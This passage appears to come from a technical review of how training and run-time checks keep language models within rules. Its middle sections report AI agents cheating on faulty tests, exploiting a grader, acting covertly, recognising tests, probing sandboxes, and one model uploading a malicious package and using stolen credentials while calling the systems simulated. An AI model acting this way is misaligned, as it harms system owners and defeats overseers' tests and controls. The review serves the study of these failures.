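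Reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks may do less harm than supervised fine-tuning. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared models before and after training on mathematics or code. The rate of harmful answers rose by about 25 percentage points on average after supervised fine-tuning and fell by about 3 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The average hides a difference between starting models, which shows up on the largest of the five test sets:

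| Starting model | Later training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning (GRPO), mathematics | 62.6% | 52.6% |
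| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning (REINFORCE++), mathematics | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

On this test set, only the specialised mathematics model, which initially gave harmful answers most of the time, became safer. In the other four comparisons, the rate of harmful answers rose by a small to moderate amount. For the 32-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning still reduced safety much less than either supervised method. But the supervised models also learned from different data, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

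Cho and colleagues prove that if task success and safety are statistically independent under the starting model for each prompt, the optimum of the penalised objective is exactly as safe as the starting model. As the formula for the optimal policy shows, training reweights outputs by their reward, and a reward unrelated to safety leaves the share of safe outputs unchanged. A mathematics reward gives zero reward to every answer to a harmful request, so the condition holds automatically for those requests. The theorem does not cover changes that spread from mathematics prompts to harmful ones through shared parameters, which is how fine-tuning on unrelated tasks damages safety.

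### Other languages and longer conversations

Safety training carries over unevenly to other languages. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, cites earlier work in which RLHF reduced harmful output by about 45% in languages with plenty of training text but by only 20% in languages with little. If 10% of outputs were harmful before RLHF, these reductions would leave about 5.5% and 8%.

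*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) trained Llama-8B on safety data in one language at a time and tested it in all of them. English data gave the best results across languages, while Latvian and Lithuanian data gave the worst. Results were similar within related pairs such as Polish and Czech. After English-only training, the larger Llama-70B was less safe than Llama-8B in languages with little training text.

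*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) used human ratings and found that safeguards in other widely used languages tended to be only slightly weaker than in English. The gap varied by type of harm, and protection was weakest against deliberate attempts to get around the rules.

In a long conversation, the prompt includes everything written so far, including earlier violations. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which was forbidden. Some agents saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted on the first problem. On a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes,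 the rate was 39%. Starting a new conversation thus removed most of the effect.

### Training against covert action

A model that acts through tools can do harm without receiving a harmful request. Safety rules for such cases concern the consequences of the model's actions, which refusal training may barely address. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026) tested preference training on models that take images and text, and found that it taught them to recognise openly malicious requests much better than hidden harmful consequences.

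OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming in a test (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). The models learned to reason about a written set of principles before acting, first from supervised examples and then through reinforcement learning.

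The researchers tested the trained models in 26 evaluations, covering more than 180 environments chosen to differ greatly from the training tasks. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in about 13% of cases before training and 0.4% afterwards. This is one of the clearest examples of a trained rule holding in unfamiliar settings, although the study does not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the supervised examples. Training also largely stopped models from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had taught them, but the researchers still found some failures when they searched further.

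The models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert action and that a lack of it made such action more common. They therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising tests.

If a model can often tell when it is being tested, evaluations could understate how often it acts covertly in real use. Suppose it acts covertly in 0.1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it recognises half of all tests, evaluators measure a rate of 2.55%. If it learns to recognise 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.59%, even though the two underlying rates haven't changed. If it suspects a test 10% of the time in real use, it acts covertly in about 4.5% of cases.

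### When a model says the world is simulated

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also accompany more harmful behaviour. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models ran without the cyber safeguards used in the released products.

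The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository and used credentials from a system that installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as simulated. In July, Anthropic accepted this explanation and called the incidents closer to operational failures. It withdrew that view after altering the evidence at points in the transcript and rerunning the model from there. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to judge the systems real when they saw the same evidence without the preceding context. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued its task recklessly.

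The other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It was much less likely to proceed when given more clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped after realising that its target was real, but carried on in most reruns.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show what they would do on a real system. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested models on an exercise that had mixed signs of being real and no permitted solution.

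### Measurements of whole products

Anthropic also gave its models tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking the boundary of a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Mythos 5 was again the most likely to leave it. Anthropic calls building tests that represent how a model behaves in real use an open research problem, so even a low rate in a test like this is hard to apply outside it.

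Cheating rates also vary widely between models, even from one developer. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents could see a record of their teammates' work. When the record contained no accepted cheat, 44% of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated, compared with 17% for gpt-5.6-terra and 9% for gpt-4.1. A single accepted cheat raised these rates to 96%, 58% and 86%, moving gpt-4.1 from the lowest rate to the second highest. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations.

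*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by the evaluator METR, includes 44 cases outside tests in which agents acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. A violation rate can't be calculated from a list of known incidents, because nobody has counted the tasks that went well.

These figures are for whole products, which differ in pretraining data, supervised training, reward design, instructions and the software around the model, so they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Any of these differences could explain the fall from roughly 80% to roughly 30% between Mythos 5 and the newer Claude models.

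Anthropic's assessment comes closer to isolating the cause of one behaviour, biased reasoning. Its researchers found biased reasoning in reinforcement learning transcripts, but the rate did not rise during training, so the tasks did not seem to reward it directly. Adding training environments aimed at good conduct reduced it on a separate test. The company found no single root cause for the behaviour of Mythos 5.

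### Cheating that spreads between agents

Other agents can change a model's behaviour without further training. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, all using released models with fixed weights and instructions that forbade cheating. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

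Agents seem to take the acceptance of a cheat as permission to copy it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when one added line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But the record also showed agents a method that worked, and no honest solution could pass the faulty test. This helps explain why 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they could see.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall cheating rate at 12% after three rounds; without warnings, it reached 30%. Cheating did not always carry over, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the networks' second problem.

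Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments the researcher had planted the first cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so which models cheat more may depend on the setting.

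Import AI (2026) describes a case at Google DeepMind in which nobody had planted a cheat. A team of 100 agents working on 71 open mathematics problems had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the remaining 34 marked as solved. A violation rate measured on single agents can therefore greatly underestimate the rate for the same model in a team.

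### Inputs chosen to provoke a violation

When someone is trying to make the model fail, a low average failure rate offers little protection, because they search for the inputs where the trained rule is weakest. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training makes existing refusal behaviour more likely but does not remove the ability to produce harmful content, which an unfamiliar input can bring out. In a public contest described in March 2026 on *Latest News*, the news page of the security company Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 leading models through material that the models read while working, and every model failed at least once.

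Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask whether training could ever prevent this. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = ε · P_bad + (1 − ε) · P_good.

Safety training makes ε small. A prompt s then changes the balance by Bayes' rule:

odds of the bad part after s = ε/(1 − ε) × P_bad(s)/P_good(s).

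Text that is more typical of the bad part therefore gives that part more weight. The theorem is that if ε is above zero and the two parts remain distinguishable however long the text becomes, some prompt makes the model behave almost as badly as the bad part alone. Another theorem, with stronger assumptions, extends this to conversations made up of short messages.

The required prompt length grows slowly as ε shrinks. Suppose each sentence adds 1 to the natural logarithm of the odds of the bad part against the good one. If ε is one in a million, 14 sentences are enough to make the bad part as likely as the good one. Making ε a thousand times smaller adds only seven sentences.

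A positive probability alone does not guarantee that a behaviour can be prompted, although the result is often summarised that way. The summary holds within the theorem's framework, which also requires the bad behaviour to persist. If a model writes a harmful sentence with a probability of 0.1% whatever came before, no prompt can raise that rate. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because a hundred harmful sentences in a row have a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰ and longer runs are rarer still, so no lasting bad part can have a fixed positive weight.

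Any distribution can be split into a better and a worse part, so describing the model as a mixture assumes little. The stronger assumption is that the parts stay distinct, so that each new sentence of bad text adds evidence for the bad part. Wolf and colleagues support this with experiments on LLaMA models, whose internal representations roughly separated good from bad behaviour and whose output moved towards the bad part as they read more of its text. Shallow safety training is consistent with this account, since a harmful opening makes a harmful continuation likely. Methods that teach recovery try to prevent that continuation, but the weaker recovery after 500 tokens suggests that they only partly succeed. Wolf and colleagues also saw preliminary signs that RLHF makes the bad part easier to distinguish, which would shorten the prompt needed to elicit bad behaviour.

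The main theorem does not establish how often such a prompt would occur or how hard it would be to find one for a particular product. If each sentence added only 0.01 to the log-odds, overcoming the same one-in-a-million weight would take about 1,400 sentences, which might exceed the length the model accepts. A model can therefore be open to provocation in Wolf and colleagues' sense and still have a very low violation rate among ordinary users, who have no reason to write such a prompt. That rate does not bound the violation rate for someone who keeps searching for one.

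## Adding a check when the model runs

A check at run time uses a program to inspect the model's output and withhold anything that breaks the rule. If the program judges correctly, it guarantees that no released output breaks the rule, even when a prompt is written to provoke a violation. The check requires extra computation and sometimes changes what the model writes.

### GUARD

Kim and colleagues combine training with rejection sampling in their method, GUARD:

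1. Train a copy of the base model towards the filtered distribution g. This copy, a′, is the proposal.
2. Draw an output from a′ and run the checker on it.
3. If the output passes, return it. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Every returned output passes the checker. The outputs follow the proposal's own filtered distribution,

g′(y) = a′(y) · b(y) / Z′,

where Z′ is the proposal's acceptance rate. If the proposal is the untrained base model, g′ equals g. Otherwise, g′ can differ from g, and the identity below measures the difference. On permitted outputs a′(y) = Z′ · g′(y), and substituting this into the average of log(g(y)/a′(y)) over outputs from g gives

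KL(g ‖ a′) = KL(g ‖ g′) − log Z′.

An earlier section used the same split to separate a policy's violations from its loss of variety. The first term measures how much the final outputs are distorted, and the second is the natural logarithm of the average number of draws the loop takes, 1/Z′. Neither term can be negative, so the total is an upper bound on both. If training brings the total down to 1.5, the distortion is at most 1.5 and the average number of draws is at most e^1.5, or about 4.5.

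A lower total tightens both bounds, but one of the terms can still rise. Reward training can bring the acceptance rate close to 1 but leave the model repeating a few sentences. Rejection sampling then removes the remaining violations but can't recover permitted outputs that the proposal no longer generates. The distributional policy gradient suits GUARD better than reward training because it minimises KL(g ‖ a′) directly.

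### The two GUARD experiments

| | Passage must contain "amazing" | Story must end happily |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Gemma-2B | GPT-2, fine-tuned on short stories |
| Acceptance rate before training | 0.0023 | 0.005 |
| Acceptance rate after training | 0.416 | 0.306 |
| Average draws before training | 435 | 200 |
| Average draws after training | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Violations by the trained model without the check | 58% | 69% |

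After training, the check needed about 180 times less compute in the first task and about 60 times less in the second. Without the check, both trained models still broke the rule more than half the time.

The final passages stayed fairly close to the filtered distribution, with a divergence of 0.633. Overlap in five-word sequences between passages was 0.032 for the filtered distribution, 0.040 for GUARD and 0.156 when Kim and colleagues asked the model to use the word and rejected passages without it. Supervised training also did worse than GUARD. It drew its examples from the unchanged base model, so 800,000 samples yielded only about 1,840 compliant passages, and the model soon stopped improving.

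A way to guarantee the word that takes less compute is to let the model write freely and force "amazing" as the last token if it hasn't appeared. This sampler had a divergence of 6.06, almost the same as the base model's 6.07. The word still appears naturally about as rarely as before, and nearly all the remaining passages end with a forced "amazing".

### What rejection sampling costs

With an acceptance rate of 0.416, ten draws all fail about 0.5% of the time (0.584¹⁰). For the stories, all ten fail 2.6% of the time. A service with a time limit therefore needs a fallback, such as an error message or a fixed answer that obeys the rule. To use the fallback for only one request in a million, the service would have to allow up to 26 draws with the trained word model and about 6,000 with the base model. Drawing in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

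An average acceptance rate can hide prompts that need many draws. Suppose the model passes 80% of the time on half of the prompts and 1% of the time on the other half. It then needs about 51 draws per answer, averaged over prompts, because the hard prompts need an average of 100 each. Calculating from the overall acceptance rate of about 40% would give only 2.5.

Training the word model also took 800,000 samples. The trained model then needed about 432 fewer draws per accepted passage, so training reduced the total number of samples only after about 1,850 accepted passages. Kim and colleagues note that training is unnecessary if the base model already passes often enough. At an acceptance rate of 50%, for example, plain rejection sampling takes only two draws on average.

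### Why masking distorts the output

Masking avoids repeated draws but distorts the output probabilities. In the earlier two-word example, masking "bad" made "not good" and "very good" equally likely, although their probabilities under g are 10% and 90%.

At each step, masking divides the probabilities of the permitted tokens by their total. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that these divisions multiply along the output, so masking most raises the probability of outputs where the model was least likely to stay within the rule. For example, the base model writes "not good" with a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and "very good" with a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Masking divides the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.9, so both become 0.5.

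The exact correction multiplies the probability of each candidate first word by the chance that the model would then finish without breaking the rule. This gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for "not" and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for "very", which rescale to 10% and 90%. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) notes that this chance is intractable to compute exactly for real models, because it depends on every possible continuation.

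Training reduces the distortion that masking adds. If a trained model gives permitted tokens at least 99.9% of the probability at each of 100 steps, masking raises the probability of any permitted output by at most 11%.

### Corrections from 2025 and 2026

One approach is to estimate the chance of a valid ending. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to do this for bit-vector expressions, which combine strings of 0s and 1s, and for database queries. They sampled 1,000 unmasked outputs per grammar and labelled each by whether it parsed. The small model learned to predict the label from the parser's state and the next token, and they used its predictions to adjust the masked probabilities. On average, this method's divergence from g was between a fifth and a quarter of masking's, and it took at most 1.25 times as long. The guarantee still holds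 because the correction only reweights tokens that the mask allows.

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) makes rejection sampling more efficient by recording every forbidden next token at each position the model passes through, then removing the probability of those continuations from later draws. In the paper's small example, ruling out only the opening that failed would remove 9% of the probability, while ruling out all the forbidden tokens along the way removes almost two thirds. The method never removes a permitted output, so accepted outputs still follow g exactly.

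On 1,034 questions that Llama 3.1 8B had to translate into database queries, the results were:

| Method | Correct queries | Draws per query |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Plain rejection sampling | 57.6% | 2.06 |
| Constrained adaptive rejection sampling | 57.8% | 1.11 |

Masking's distortion therefore lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, even though its queries followed the grammar. But constrained adaptive rejection sampling can be too slow. In one test that required database test files, no exact method, including this one, produced 100 valid files from the Qwen models within 2,000 attempts. Parys and colleagues explain that the method works poorly when a violation shows only late in the output, because each failure then rules out very little. Violations of the "amazing" rule show up late in this way, so a trained proposal is more useful there.

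Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, start from a complete draft and build a simpler distribution around it, in which the tokens are independent. They condition this distribution on the rule, draw samples from it, then reweight and resample them using the original model's probabilities. The outputs always obey the rule and approximately follow g.

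Ordinary masking can also fail to produce a valid output. A model writing JSON may keep opening brackets, each legal, until it reaches the length limit. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, found that only 95–99% of function calls generated with ordinary masking satisfied their format. For rules that a finite automaton can express, they work backwards from the length limit and also mask any token that would leave too little room to finish. Compliance rose to 100%, and generation took 1.10 times as long as without constraints, compared with 1.08 for ordinary masking.

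Dang and colleagues also added estimates of how likely each continuation was to finish validly. These raised accuracy on database queries from 66.8% to 67.9% with four partial outputs running in parallel, but lowered it from 59.0% to 56.2% with only one. On function calls, generation with the estimates was 3 to 10 times slower than unconstrained generation.

### Shields for sequences of actions

An agent that controls a machine or uses software can't discard a finished run and try again, because its actions have already had effects. A shield checks each action before the agent takes it. It either gives the agent a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

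*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the idea with a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litre flows out whether it is open or closed. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening it at 95 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but the tank could gain 6 litres and overflow before the valve can close. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres.

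The method finds such limits by treating the task as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move. It first finds the states from which the controller can avoid a violation forever. The shield then allows only actions that lead to one of these states, whatever the environment does.

Shielding requires a model of everything the environment might do, but not of how likely each event is. The guarantee holds only if the model is right. If water could flow in at 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could overfill the tank. A model that allows for too many possibilities is safe, but it makes the shield block useful actions.

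For some rules, the model can be very simple. A shield for "never send an email outside the company after opening a confidential file" only has to track the agent's own actions and block external email once the agent has opened such a file. A rule against deleting irreplaceable data is harder, because the shield must predict what each command will do.

Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield active after training. Penalising blocked actions doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids them. If training instead credits a blocked action with the reward of its replacement, it doesn't discourage the policy from choosing the blocked action.

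When the environment is uncertain, a shield can limit risk instead of excluding it. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, train a backup policy to be as safe as possible. The shield allows an action from the main policy only if the risk of ever breaking the rule, with the backup in control from then on, is below a limit for that step. The total risk is then at most the sum of these limits, plus any risk in the backup policy from the start. The strength of the guarantee depends on what the developer knows:

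| Knowledge of the environment | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|
| The probability of every transition | From the start of training |
| Probabilities estimated from experience | With high probability, after enough visits to every state and action |
| No model, with the risk learned directly | Once learning has converged |

The second guarantee can require an unrealistic amount of experience. With 100 states, a ten-step horizon and a permitted error of 0.1%, the formula gives more than 10 billion visits to each combination of state and action, leaving out a constant factor. In small simulated environments, the method met its safety targets in almost all cases with far less certainty about the environment than the guarantee requires. Most of the shortfalls occurred in the larger environments. Methods that relied on penalties or Lagrange multipliers were less consistent, and those that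 met the target often earned less reward.

### Choosing between training and a check

| Situation | Choice | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A low violation rate is enough, or users run the downloaded weights themselves | Training alone | Any single output may break the rule, and the rate may rise on new prompts |
| A reliable checker exists and the base model passes often | Rejection sampling alone | All the permitted draws may fail, so the service needs a fallback |
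| A program can detect violations token by token | Masking, with a correction if accuracy or variety matters | The output may be distorted or reach the length limit unfinished |
| A reliable checker exists but the base model rarely passes | Training and rejection sampling | Some prompts may remain expensive, and training may reduce variety |
| Actions have lasting effects, and a sound model of the environment exists | A shield, with training so that it rarely has to intervene | The environment may behave in ways the model leaves out |
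| Only a fallible classifier can judge the rule | Neither can guarantee compliance; both can reduce violations | The classifier may pass a violation |

A method that runs at inference time may not be a hard check. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes a method that can draw several complete answers and return the one with the best balance of reward and cost. It returns one even if they all break the rule. The method sets its penalty on a small sample of prompts to meet a limit on average cost, and that penalty may be wrong for other kinds of prompts.

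In the last row of the table, repeated draws can even make a violation more likely to get through. Suppose an attacker finds a prompt for which every answer breaks the rule, and the classifier catches 99% of violations. A violation then gets through 1% of the time with a single draw and 9.6% of the time with up to ten. With no limit on draws, the loop always ends by returning a violation. A low limit therefore improves safety as well as saving time.

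The run-time classifier should also differ from the one used in training, because the policy may have learned to produce the violations that the training classifier misses. A different classifier or a human reviewer can catch some of these, but neither can guarantee that every output obeys the rule.
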